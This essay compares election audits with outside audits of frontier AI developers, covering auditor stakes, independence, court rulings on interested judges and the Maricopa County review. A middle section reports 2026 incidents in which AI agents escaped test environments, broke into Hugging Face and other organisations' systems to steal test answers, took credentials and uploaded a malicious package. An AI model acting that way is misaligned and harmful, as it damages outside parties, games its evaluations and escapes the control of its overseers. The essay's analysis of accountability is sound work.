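# Auditors with a stake in the outcome: elections, frontier AI developers, and what transparency can replace

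## What an audit is, and why elections are said to have no disinterested auditors

An audit is a check in which a qualified person examines an organisation's records, activities or claims and reports the result to others who will rely on it. The word comes from the Latin for "to hear", and auditors in medieval Britain listened to accounts being read aloud to catch negligence and fraud. The most familiar kind today is the financial audit, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on whether a company's statements are free of serious misstatement. Governments also audit elections, and outside bodies have begun to examine frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

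An audit involves three parties. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing*, a standard for national audit offices, lists them as the auditor, the "responsible party" (here, the audited party) and the "intended users" of the report.

| | Company accounts | Election | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited party | The company's management | The election office | The developer |
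| Auditor | An accounting firm | Often election staff or another public office, sometimes an outside firm | Outside specialists, often with access to non-public information |
| Users of the report | Shareholders, lenders, regulators | Voters, candidates, courts | Customers, investors, insurers, policymakers |

The users need an auditor because they lack access to the records, the skill to read them, or the time. They could take the audited party's word, but an organisation that assesses its own work has an obvious reason to be lenient, and it may also miss what is wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, gives both reasons. Developers do not fully understand the risks of the systems they build, and they judge a product's safety while competing to release it, which puts pressure on their safety teams to narrow the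 checks or sign off early. Even a perfectly honest company would be prone to missing risks, since people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves.

An outsider brings a fresh eye but depends on insiders to find the records and explain what they mean. Much of the work of designing an audit is therefore getting enough inside access for someone the audit's users have reason to believe.

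### What the two kinds of audit examine

Election audits check the count, the procedures, or both. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary National Standards for Election Audits* (2026), a draft from the federal agency that advises states on running elections, lists twelve types. Procedural audits check such things as whether polling places were accessible to disabled voters or whether the voting software still matches the certified version. In the best-known type, the post-election tabulation audit, officials check the count by comparing paper records with the voting system's totals, as MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* explains. A risk-limiting audit is a version that uses random samples to guarantee a minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome. In 2012, a routine hand count of sample precincts changed the outcome of two council races in Palm Beach County, Florida,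 after it showed that the reported results had credited votes to the wrong contests.

Some of the checking is arithmetic that any observer can repeat. *Auditing Elections* (2004), by the computer scientist Douglas W. Jones, describes two such checks. In each race where a voter has one vote, the votes for all the candidates, plus abstentions and invalid votes, should equal the number of ballots counted. The number of ballots counted should also match the number of people who signed in to vote, once officials have allowed for postal and provisional ballots. A gap in either check measures error. But if corrupt software moves a hundred votes from one candidate to another, the totals still match, and the auditor has to examine the ballots themselves. A bank's auditor can compare the bank's copy of a receipt with the customer's, but ballot secrecy rules out that method in elections. A polling place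 must not give voters anything that proves how they voted, so nobody can trace a vote back to the person who cast it.

An audit of a frontier AI developer covers more than an election audit and has no equivalent of ballots to recount. Brundage and colleagues divide the work into verification, which confirms a specific claim (how much computing power went into training a model, say), and evaluation, which measures what a system or a company does. The auditor may test a model's capabilities, including dangerous ones such as help with cyberattacks, as well as the safeguards meant to prevent misuse and the security meant to prevent theft of the model. The auditor may also examine whether the company follows its own safety framework, a published commitment to certain tests and precautions. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the social effects of AI, such as addiction, and models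 that a company uses only internally. When their proposal appeared in January 2026, most outside assessors did less than this, working from public information and publicly available products. Government testers in Britain and the United States had gone further, examining models before release and finding safety problems that the developers then fixed.

### The claim about elections

Companies hire outside firms to audit their accounts. According to a popular online encyclopedia's entry on election audits, election offices cannot hire an "independent, disinterested professional accounting firm" in the same way, because election results "affect everyone, including the election officials themselves", and so "truly disinterested auditors do not exist". The entry concludes that "audit transparency is required to provide credibility."

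The argument is three sentences long and leaves two assumptions unstated. The first is that anyone affected by a result has a stake in what the audit finds, which connects the fact that elections affect everyone to the claim that they have no disinterested auditors. The second is that an auditor with a stake cannot make a result believable by vouching for it. Without that assumption, an accountant with a stake might do perfectly well.

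The passage has no citation. The entry then summarises principles that American election-integrity groups drew up in the late 2000s, but those principles give a different reason for openness. The *Auditing Principles* start from the idea that elections belong to the public, so the public must be free to watch an audit and point out mistakes. Their requirements for independence are fairly loose. Authority over an audit should lie outside the office that ran the election, but that office's officials may be the best people to handle and count the ballots. The accompanying page of *Best Practices* allows the independent authority to be part of state government.

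Jones's 2004 article is a closer precedent for the encyclopedia passage, which does not cite it. Jones wrote that in the long chain from polling place to final total "every single participant has a vested interest in the outcome", and that no single authority can therefore have our complete trust. This argument is more careful than the encyclopedia's because it requires only that a trusted person might have an interest and abuse it, not that everyone has one. Jones also proposed remedies more specific than "transparency", namely keeping duplicate records in the hands of independent people and making the calculations simple enough for many observers to do their own audit. Jones did not set elections apart from business, but saw counting votes as a kind of accounting and auditing an election as similar to auditing a company.

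The encyclopedia's claim is too strong as a description of what happens. Georgia, Maryland and South Carolina hire a company to re-analyse the scanned images of their ballots, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, notes that outside groups often take part in audits. CDT (2022) adds that nobody certifies election auditors, so an election office has no licensed profession to call on. Where officials do audit their own elections, the reasons tend to be practical. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, many state laws require election officials to keep ballots and equipment in their custody, few people outside election offices know the rules well, and small offices have few staff to spare. At a hearing the Commission held on its draft (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2026), one speaker said that officials "cannot just open the books and walk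 away", and suggested bringing in people from other election offices, as Mississippi does. None of this refutes the claim, but since outsiders can be found, the serious question is whether an outsider's word would settle anything.

The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, proposed applying the ten standards that govern business audits, including auditor independence, to elections with only slight changes. In *Election Audits Should Be Required in Every State After Every Election*, its legal analyst Hans von Spakovsky argued that independent experts should do the audits because officials obviously cannot audit their own performance. Those experts would be independent of the officials but not disinterested, since they too would live under the winner.

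The Carter Center's *The Case for Nonpartisan Election Observation* directly contradicts the claim that elections have no disinterested auditors. It describes nonpartisan observers as neighbours and fellow voters who nonetheless "have no stake in the election outcome". The ACE Project, an online library on running elections, says of much the same people that they have a vested interest in their own country's democratic process, which makes it harder for them to be impartial. Both descriptions can be true, because the Carter Center is referring to a stake in which candidate wins, and the ACE Project to a stake in whether the election works.

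### Disinterested, independent, impartial

Writers on audits use "disinterested," "independent" and "impartial" almost interchangeably, but the argument about elections depends on distinguishing them. A disinterested auditor has no stake in what the audit finds. An independent auditor has no ties to the audited party and is not controlled by it, but may still have a stake. An impartial auditor judges by the evidence alone, whatever their stake.

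A county election office might hire a visiting foreign student for a week to compare ballots with machine records. The student has no vote, earns the same wage whatever the comparison shows and will soon leave the country, so is as close to disinterested as anyone is likely to get. But the student is not independent, because they work under the office's orders. Nor are they impartial, because they are bored and accept the supervisor's reading of every doubtful ballot without looking at it.

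An auditor can be independent of the office it checks and still have a stake in the result. In 2021, Republicans in the Arizona Senate had private firms review Maricopa County's presidential ballots. The lead firm did not answer to the county office whose count it was checking, but its chief executive had helped spread the false claim that the election was stolen, as the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group that studies threats to elections, pointed out at the time. Someone who has publicly announced the answer will lose credibility if the audit contradicts it, so everyone has reason to doubt that the evidence alone will decide.

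The impartial person might be a career official in the same office as the student. This official voted in the election and would like the audit to go smoothly. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission warns of this wish to portray an election as "successful". The official counts a batch by hand, finds that the office's total is wrong, and reports it.

Official texts blur the distinction. The federal draft requires both impartiality and independence, but explains independence as avoiding situations in which people could reasonably question an auditor's impartiality. Verified Voting (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the responsible use of technology in elections, objected that this merely repeats the impartiality standard. It argued that independence should be a separate safeguard, because auditors' motives matter less when they plainly cannot dictate the result. It also wanted the draft to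 separate the people who direct an audit from those who carry it out. Even biased counters cannot steer towards an expected total they do not know, and nobody can choose which ballots escape a check if a random draw selects them. The commission may never act on the comment, because the White House forced out its last three members in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump forces out Election Assistance Commission's final members ahead of the midterms* (2026).

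Outsiders can see some of these qualities more easily than others. A contract or a payroll shows who employs an auditor, but no document shows that the auditor weighed the evidence fairly. This is one reason so many rules for auditors concern their ties.

A "failed audit" can mean either an adverse finding, in which the auditor reports a fault in the audited party's work, or a missed fault, which is a real fault that the auditor did not report.

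Election officials, AI developers and their auditors all have reason to fear both. For elections, the encyclopedia proposes opening the procedure so that nobody has to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues start from nearly the opposite position on AI. They argue that public transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret, so the public needs independent auditors. If no auditor is disinterested, what can make an audit believable, and how much of that is available when an AI company chooses and pays its auditor and keeps much of the evidence to itself?

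## Stake: what auditors and audited parties stand to gain or lose

"Failed audit" can mean two nearly opposite things. It can mean that the audit found a fault, which is bad for the audited party but shows that the audit worked, or that the audit missed a fault, which benefits the audited party. The 2012 hand count in Palm Beach County failed only in the first sense, because it embarrassed the election office by showing that the totals were wrong. If the counters had let the totals stand, the office would have avoided that embarrassment, but the wrong people would have sat on the council.

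Auditors can also report a fault that does not exist. This harms the audited party much as a true report would, and it may benefit the party's opponents.

### Direction and accuracy

A person has a stake in the direction of a finding if one answer suits them better whatever the truth is, and a stake in its accuracy if they lose when the answer is wrong in either direction. Someone selling a house has a stake in the direction of the surveyor's report, since a clean report helps the sale whether or not the roof leaks. The buyer has a stake in its accuracy, since a missed leak means an expensive repair and a false alarm may lead them to pass up a good house.

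An auditor may have a stake in a particular result, which tempts them to favor it, or a stake in accuracy, which gives them a reason to be careful. Many people have both. An election official, for example, wants the audit to go smoothly and also does not want the wrong person to take office.

Stakes also differ in size. A candidate who wrongly loses an election loses a job, whereas the harm of having the wrong winner is spread across all voters, so each bears a small part of it.

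| | Loses from an adverse finding | Loses from a missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Election office | Standing, perhaps jobs, and the cost of a recount | Little at first, but more if the fault comes out later |
| Losing candidate | Nothing, and may gain the seat | The seat, if the fault changed the outcome |
| Voter | A little tax money and some confidence in the count | A small share of the harm from having the wrong winner |
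| AI developer | Sales, time before a release, investors' confidence | Clean-up costs, lawsuits and reputation, if harm follows and people trace it back |
| Developer's paid auditor | The client, and perhaps other clients | Reputation, and damages if a court blames the auditor |
| The public | Sometimes a delay to a useful product | Most of the harm |

An adverse finding would hurt the election office, the developer and the paid auditor soon and fairly certainly, while a missed fault would hurt them later, if at all. Only the losing candidate has a large and immediate reason to expose a fault. But the candidate benefits from any adverse finding that people believe, and would gain just as much from a false one.

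### When a self-interested auditor reports a fault

Suppose that an auditor has already seen a fault at a client and is deciding whether to report it. Reporting will cost the auditor an amount *R* in lost business. Staying silent risks harm, some of which will fall on the auditor. Let *p* be the chance that the fault causes harm, *h* the auditor's own share of that harm in dollars, and *q* the chance that a report would prevent it. An auditor who cares only about money will report the fault if

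*q* × *p* × *h* > *R*

The left side is the loss the auditor can expect to avoid by speaking up. If the client is worth $2 million to the auditor, the fault has a 1% chance of causing harm, and a report has a 50% chance of preventing it, then *h* must exceed $2 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.01), which is $400 million. Very few auditors would personally lose that much from a client's accident.

Now suppose the fault would do $10 billion of damage, shared equally among the 300 million people of a large country, including the auditor. Reporting it is worth $50 million to the population as a whole, 25 times the business the auditor would lose, but the auditor's share of that benefit is about 17 cents. The total damage would have to be $120 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's annual economic output, for an equal share of it to reach $400 million.

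Everyone else in the country is in the same position. They would all be better off if somebody reported the fault, but no one person's share of the harm is large enough to justify giving up $2 million. A stake shared by everyone therefore doesn't give any individual enough reason to report. Whether such a small stake can bias an auditor, and so disqualify them, is a separate question.

The result depends on *R* as much as on *h*. A volunteer watching a ballot count has no contract to lose, so 17 cents might be enough reason to report a fault. For a losing candidate, *R* is negative because reporting a fault may win them the seat. Auditors who depend on the audited party for future work have the most to lose by reporting a fault.

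An auditor may also depend on developers for access instead of fees. An outside group that studies AI developers needs their data and cooperation, and a developer can withdraw both. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, acknowledged this tension but thought that Redwood mostly avoided it. He wrote that being shut out by developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". In the model's terms, Redwood has a low *R* because it has other work to do. An organisation that only tests developers' unreleased models would have a much higher *R*.

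Fines, lawsuits and lost reputation raise *h* for a particular auditor. An auditor who reports a fault can also usually avoid these penalties, even if the client ignores the report and the accident happens. This benefit does not depend on *q*, so the threshold in the example falls from $400 million to $200 million. But an auditing firm worth $50 million cannot lose $200 million. It would report only faults with more than a 4% chance of causing harm, and that assumes somebody could later prove that it knew about them.

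Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books, has become the standard example for both sides of this argument. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), an article from a group that campaigns for AI legislation, cites the firm's collapse as evidence that auditors stake their reputation on what they sign. A commenter under Buck's post drew the opposite lesson, that Andersen kept quiet because Enron was too big a client to lose. Both accounts can be true, because the threat to the whole firm existed all along and did not stop the people who handled the client from signing. Those people stood to lose Enron's business directly, while the damage from the collapse also fell on thousands of colleagues who lost their jobs.

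The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which lead many auditors to report faults at their own expense. Experiments on paid auditors give a better idea of how far payment biases their judgement. The model also assumes that the auditor has already seen a fault. An auditor who wants to avoid choosing whether to report one can look less hard, which is easier than staying silent about a known fault and harder for anyone to prove.

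### Does a developer harmed by missed faults want an honest audit?

One reply is that a missed fault also hurts the AI developer. If its product causes a disaster, the company may lose customers, face lawsuits and have to withdraw the product. A sensible developer should therefore want an honest auditor, even when the developer is paying for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues give this some support, arguing that rigorous audits can catch problems before they become costly incidents, help a developer win contracts, provide evidence in court, and give insurers the data they need to offer cover. The first benefit comes from finding faults, but the others come mostly from passing. A developer that wants to reassure customers therefore has a stake in a favorable finding, though a limited one, because a certificate from an auditor known to pass everyone would not reassure them.

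In 2026, AI agents from two leading developers left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The incidents show who bore the loss from faults the developers had missed, and who told the public.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI (2026), the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers.

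Hugging Face, the victim, went public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an AI agent, but the company did not yet know whose model was behind it. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace stolen credentials and bring in forensic specialists. OpenAI, whose security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, identified its own models as the source five days later. It helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to a programme that offers OpenAI models for cyber defence. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

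OpenAI itself spent 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to work out what its agents had done. Experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that computing at between $4 million and $15 million, some or all of which may have come out of the existing research budget. An OpenAI engineer also said the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve security.

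According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' full records and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. OpenAI had publicly committed to neither by late July. The $100 million was the amount he demanded, not an estimate of the damage. Delangue also had a stake in how people explained the incident, because an AI escaping on its own would be a new problem for the whole field and might justify a fund, while a test that an engineer had set up badly would be one company's mistake.

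Unlike in OpenAI's case, most of the victims in Anthropic's case did not know they had been affected. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In the most serious incident, a model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

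The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic contacted all three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. It published its account on 30 July, so the public learned of the intrusions from the company responsible. This is the best evidence in the episode that a developer will report its own faults. But Anthropic reported them only after a rival's much larger incident had made the subject public, and by then silence was riskier and an admission less unusual.

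The intrusions began in or around a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic. Neither company had realised that the environment was connected to the internet. Both therefore had a stake in the explanation. Irregular helped with Anthropic's review and started its own investigation.

In September the European Commission said it was investigating another incident, from May, after reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report.

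#### Liability, reputation and staff

A developer's most direct reason to want its faults found is that it may have to pay for the harm they cause. A California law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. In September 2026 a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The group, which was not the victim, sought a court order restricting OpenAI's practices rather than compensation. Such an order could cost the company more than damages would.

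OpenAI and Anthropic face possible EU investigations and fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the fine could reach $300 million, many times the estimated computing bill for OpenAI's investigation. A fine that large could give a developer a strong interest in accurate audits even when its victims have lost little.

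Whether anyone will have to pay is uncertain, and a developer will give less weight to a penalty that a court may never impose. *When AI becomes the hacker*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, points out that the main American law against hacking requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. It suggests that a negligence claim may fit better, since the company chose to switch off safeguards and the environment failed to contain the AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers in Europe dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers such incidents at all.

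Reputation had a more immediate effect on OpenAI. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the breach to influence the price. That gave OpenAI a reason to fix the problem and to be seen fixing it, and many people praised its openness. But a developer concerned about its reputation is keener to learn about a fault than to let others learn about it, so it might want an honest auditor who reports only to its managers.

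The staff are in a similar position. An accident could harm them as well as everyone else, and some of them would be the first to clean up after it. They may also own shares. OpenAI's planned listing promised employees and executives large payouts, which gave them a concentrated stake in good news. A former employee told Fortune that friends still at the company had become reluctant to talk about the breach, and that the company had probably told them not to. One person's impression is weak evidence about a large workforce, but it is consistent with these incentives.

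#### Why the developer's stake may be too small

Much of the harm from a fault falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test and no share in what OpenAI hoped to learn from it. The Mondaq article quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called this "a classic externality", meaning a cost that one party's activity imposes on others. Unless a court, a regulator or a settlement makes the developer pay for that harm, the developer's own losses understate the value of finding the fault.

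Even perfect liability law could not make a company pay for all the harm from a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and its shareholders normally lose no more than their shares. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Someone who could not pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to be careful, because they pay nothing for damage beyond what they own. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover damages they could not have paid anyway.

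If a developer worth $500 billion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $5 billion. The developer's expected loss is at most $500 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If an audit would certainly find the fault and allow the company to fix it, at a total cost of $1 billion, society should want the audit, but the developer would have a financial reason to refuse it. This cap on losses didn't affect the 2026 intrusions, which were far too small to bankrupt either company, but it matters for the disasters that people most want AI audits to prevent.

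An insurer that covers a developer's accidents could supply part of the missing motive, because it has a concentrated stake in accurate audits. It loses money if an auditor misses a fault, and it loses a customer if a false alarm makes the cover too expensive. However, Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks are new, hard to measure and possibly enormous.

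Competition weakens the developer's motive further. An audit takes time and money, and so does fixing the problems it finds. OpenAI said that the controls it introduced after the breach slowed its research. A rival that skips such precautions can make similar claims about safety while spending less, and customers cannot easily tell the difference. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation in audits, so that careful developers do not fall behind careless ones. A developer might sincerely want strict audits for every company but not want to be the only one that has them.

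Finally, a developer acts on its own estimate of the danger. If a fault has a 1% chance of causing harm and the company believes the chance is 0.1%, it will value an audit at a tenth of what it is worth, however much it stands to lose. According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI wrote in its own report that in late May it had seen models escaping their test environment and had let the evaluation continue. The company may have been optimistic or in a hurry, but either way, its stake in avoiding an accident was not enough to make it stop when it saw a warning weeks before the July breach.

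## Disinterest: whether being affected by an election disqualifies an auditor

A stake shared by a whole country gives no single auditor much reason to report a fault. The encyclopedia's argument about elections treats the same kind of stake as enough to disqualify every possible auditor. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. An election result affects everyone.
2. Anyone affected by a result has a stake in what an audit of it finds.
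3. An auditor with a stake cannot make a result credible by vouching for it.
4. Therefore no auditor's word can make an election result credible, and something else must.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, although the encyclopedia does not show that the "something else" must be transparency. Each premise has exceptions, however, and they show which part of the argument is worth keeping.

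### Foreign observers

Most elections do not affect everyone. A council race in a Florida suburb makes no difference to an accountant in Norway, and hardly any to one in Orlando. A county that wanted an unaffected auditor could find one a few hours' drive away. An American presidential election comes closest to affecting everyone, because the winner sets tariffs and commands armies that matter a great deal abroad.

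Bolivia tried foreign auditors in 2019. After a disputed presidential election, the government of Evo Morales invited the Organization of American States, a body of the region's governments, to audit the count, and promised to accept its findings. Carlos Mesa, the runner-up, rejected the arrangement because the government had made it without him. The auditors then reported serious manipulation. Morales resigned the same day under pressure from protesters and the army, and accused the organisation of serving the United States.

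Each candidate objected when the audit seemed likely to help the other. The auditors came from abroad, so they would not have to live under the winner, and neither candidate accused them of having that stake. But being foreign gave the candidates another reason for suspicion, and they complained about who had invited the auditors and who backed them.

### Taxpayers, and a mayor paid out of fines

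Disqualifying every auditor who is affected by what they audit would end most public auditing. A state auditor who examines the highway department pays the taxes that fund it and drives on its roads. Hardly anyone objects, partly because the stake is so small. A 17-cent share in a national disaster is too little to make an auditor either speak up or lie. As a taxpayer, the auditor also benefits mostly from accuracy, since taxpayers lose when an audit misses waste and gain nothing from a false alarm.

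Judges, like auditors, are supposed to go by the evidence alone, and courts have had to decide how large a stake disqualifies a judge. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try people from anywhere in the county for alcohol offences, without a jury. The mayor of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people, convicted Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid. The mayor received fees in these cases only if he convicted. The village kept a share of the fines, and the mayor had told residents that he would keep the "Liquor Court" going if the village needed the money.

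The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that no judge may have "a direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in finding against a defendant. It repeated the phrase in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972).

The mayor's financial stake was far larger than an ordinary resident's. Between May and December 1923, the fines brought the village $4,471.25 for general use, or about $4 per inhabitant. The mayor collected $696.35 in fees and costs, roughly 170 times the amount per inhabitant. Ohio's lawyers had argued that a mayor's interest as a taxpayer did not disqualify him from judging. The U.S. Supreme Court did not make every such interest a constitutional matter, and it later noted in *Caperton v. Massey Coal* that *Tumey* had left "remoteness of interest" largely to legislatures.

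On this reasoning, an auditor who merely has a vote in the election is like the resident with the $4 share. An election director who audits the office's own count is in a worse position. Part of the case against the mayor was that he was responsible for the village's finances, which the fines improved. In *Ward*, the Court went further and ruled against a mayor who kept no fees himself but whose village relied on income from fines. Similarly, the director may earn nothing extra from a clean audit but is responsible for the office's reputation.

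The best defence of the encyclopedia's argument, though, is that money is a poor measure of what people want from an election. Someone may gain nothing personally from a candidate's victory and still want it badly enough to miscount, because they believe the other candidate would ruin the country. That person has a strong stake in which way the audit comes out, even though the election result affects them no more than it affects their neighbours. They are unfit to audit because of how much they care who wins, and people vary enormously in that. Many voters would not risk their job for any candidate, but it is hard for others to tell them apart from the voters who would miscount.

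### When every judge has the same stake

The taxpayer's stake is too small to worry about. But in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Will* (1980), every judge who could have heard the case had a direct financial stake in it. Congress had blocked or cancelled pay rises for federal judges in four successive years. Thirteen judges sued, relying on the constitutional clause that forbids cutting judges' pay while they are in office.

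Federal law requires a judge with a financial interest in a case to step aside so that another can hear it, but here no disinterested judge was available. The trial court gave the first lawsuit to a newly appointed judge who had taken office too late to belong to either group claiming back pay. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that even this judge had an interest in the outcome, and that all the justices did too.

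The justices heard the case under the rule of necessity, which holds that a judge with an interest must decide a case if nobody else can. The earliest recorded use dates from 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case to which he was a party because nobody had the power to appoint a substitute. The Court reasoned that disqualification exists to give people a fair hearing, and that disqualifying every judge would leave them with no hearing. It then decided for the judges on two of the four years and against them on the other two. The justices therefore ruled partly against their own financial interest, though this does not prove that they were impartial.

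If every possible auditor of an election has the same stake, that stake, however real, cannot be a reason to reject any one of them, because the alternative is no audit. But necessity excuses only a stake that nobody can avoid. An election director cannot claim necessity for auditing the office's own count when the director of the next county could do it. Both may care who becomes president, but the first director's reputation also depends on that count.

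The rule of necessity also determines only who may decide, not whether voters will trust the result. A court can enforce its judgment against people who think the judges were biased, but nobody can order voters to feel reassured by an audit.

### The losing side

An auditor's stake in the outcome casts doubt mainly on findings that favor the auditor's side. A finding against that side can still be believed. If a candidate's own observers recount a precinct and report that their candidate lost it, their loyalty makes the report more believable.

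Accounting firms already count votes for prizes, which gives some idea of what a neutral firm can achieve. PwC and its predecessor have counted the ballots for the Academy Awards since the 1930s. The Academy does not publish the totals, so losing nominees have little besides the firm's word, and they accept it. In 2017, a PwC partner handed the presenters the wrong envelope, and they announced *La La Land* as best picture when *Moonlight* had won. People blamed carelessness rather than favouritism, and the Academy kept PwC on.

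This is credibility with almost no transparency, similar to what the encyclopedia supposes a disinterested accountant could provide. The same arrangement would probably not be credible in a presidential election, because the firm's partners vote and donate to candidates, and its clients care about tax and regulation. A losing candidate could use these ties to accuse the firm of bias, and millions of supporters would be ready to believe it, whereas a losing award nominee who made the same accusation would mostly look petty.

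The claim that truly disinterested auditors do not exist is therefore too strong. A more defensible claim is that no auditor exists whose neutrality every losing side would accept. This claim is about what the losers believe, so it would hold even if the auditor were perfectly disinterested. It is a prediction, not a logical truth, and most losing candidates concede without any audit, but audits have to account for those who do not. At the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Election Audit Standards Hearing* (2026), Mark Earley, who runs elections in Leon County, Florida, described the losers of campaigns as a big part of the audience to whom officials must prove their results.

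Bill Kresse, a professor of auditing and former Chicago election commissioner, told the hearing that transparency "only takes you so far", which is a reason not to replace auditors with openness. He compared it to buying a house. The seller can open every door, but a buyer who knows nothing about heating systems will learn little from looking, and one who wants to get out of the contract may see faults that aren't there. The buyer therefore needs an independent, qualified inspector. In a national survey Kresse had just conducted, 72% of respondents said that having certified election auditors check elections would increase their confidence.

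That figure probably overstates the effect. Kresse heads an institute of election auditors, so he has a stake in the answer, and people more readily approve of a certified auditor before one has announced that their candidate lost. But the point about expertise still holds. An auditor who convinces most of the public is useful even if the defeated candidate never accepts the result. Since some people may remain unconvinced, officials have reason to support the auditor's findings with other evidence, though it still matters who the auditor is.

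### Why an accounting firm cannot simply take over

Even an accounting firm that everybody trusted could not audit an election the way it audits a company. One reason is that the secret ballot prevents the firm from checking the election office's records with individual voters, as it might check a company's records with customers. Ricky Hatch, the clerk and auditor of Weber County, Utah, told the hearing that such outside confirmation is much stronger evidence than a statement from the people under audit.

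Hatch, who trained as an auditor of computer systems, described two checks that auditors run in opposite directions. To test completeness, they start with the ballots voters handed in and confirm that officials counted each one or rejected it for a legitimate reason. To test validity, they start with the published votes and trace them back to legitimate voters. In an election, the second check can only compare totals, such as 100,000 ballots against 100,000 voters.

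Ballot secrecy can limit what an auditor publishes. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission gives the example of a precinct where only one person votes. Publishing that precinct's results would reveal the person's choices, so officials may have to combine them with a larger precinct's results in their reports.

Custody is another obstacle. Where the law requires election officials to keep control of the ballots at all times, an outside firm has to work in front of the people it is checking. It also depends on them to have kept the ballots safe before it arrived. Giving the firm custody would solve that problem, but the losing side could then accuse it of tampering.

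Election auditors also have very little time. A large American company has 60 days after the end of its financial year to file audited accounts, and its auditors begin work well before the year ends. An election audit meant to correct a wrong outcome should finish before officials certify the result, which in many places leaves only days or a few weeks. A company can restate its accounts years later, but once the wrong candidate takes office, nobody can undo all the votes they cast and the contracts they sign.

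### The Maricopa County review

Arizona provided a real test of hiring an outside private firm. Joe Biden won the state in 2020 by about 10,500 votes, and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, by about 45,000. In early 2021, the county's board, which had four Republicans among its five members, hired two federally accredited testing laboratories to examine its voting machines. The laboratories found no sign of tampering, but Republican leaders in the state Senate wanted a much broader review.

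The Senate used its legal powers to obtain the county's ballots and machines, and its president, Karen Fann, chose a Florida cybersecurity company called Cyber Ninjas to lead the work. The company had no experience of auditing elections, and its chief executive had already spread the stolen-election claim. The Senate agreed to pay $150,000. Cyber Ninjas later disclosed that it had received another $5.7 million from private groups, several of them led by prominent allies of Donald Trump who were campaigning to overturn the result.

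Starting in April 2021, workers in a Phoenix arena hand-counted the presidential and U.S. Senate votes on about 2.1 million ballots. Three people at each table kept separate tallies as the ballots passed them on a turntable. Other workers photographed the ballots and examined the paper, partly to test a theory that someone had smuggled in fake ballots from Asia containing bamboo fibres.

The company presented its report in September, eight months after Biden took office. Its hand count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer, which widened Biden's lead by 360. The report also listed tens of thousands of ballots as questionable, many of them because the company had matched voters to other records by little more than a name and a year of birth. In a county of over four million people, that method produces many false matches. The state's Republican attorney general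 later investigated 282 voters the company had listed as dead and found that only one had been dead at the time of the election.

The hand count changed few minds, though it should have been the most persuasive part of the report because it went against what the firm's backers had hoped to find. Trump said the report had uncovered undeniable evidence of fraud, and his supporters could point to the list of questionable ballots. The county and many election specialists had objected to the methods from the start, so they could hardly treat the same count as strong confirmation. The firm also fought requests for its records. In January 2022, a judge began fining it $50,000 a day for withholding them, and it announced it was shutting down.

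The review also illustrates the problem of custody. In May 2021, about a month after the Senate's contractors received the voting machines, Arizona's secretary of state advised the county that nobody could be sure they were safe to use again. Replacing them cost nearly $3 million.

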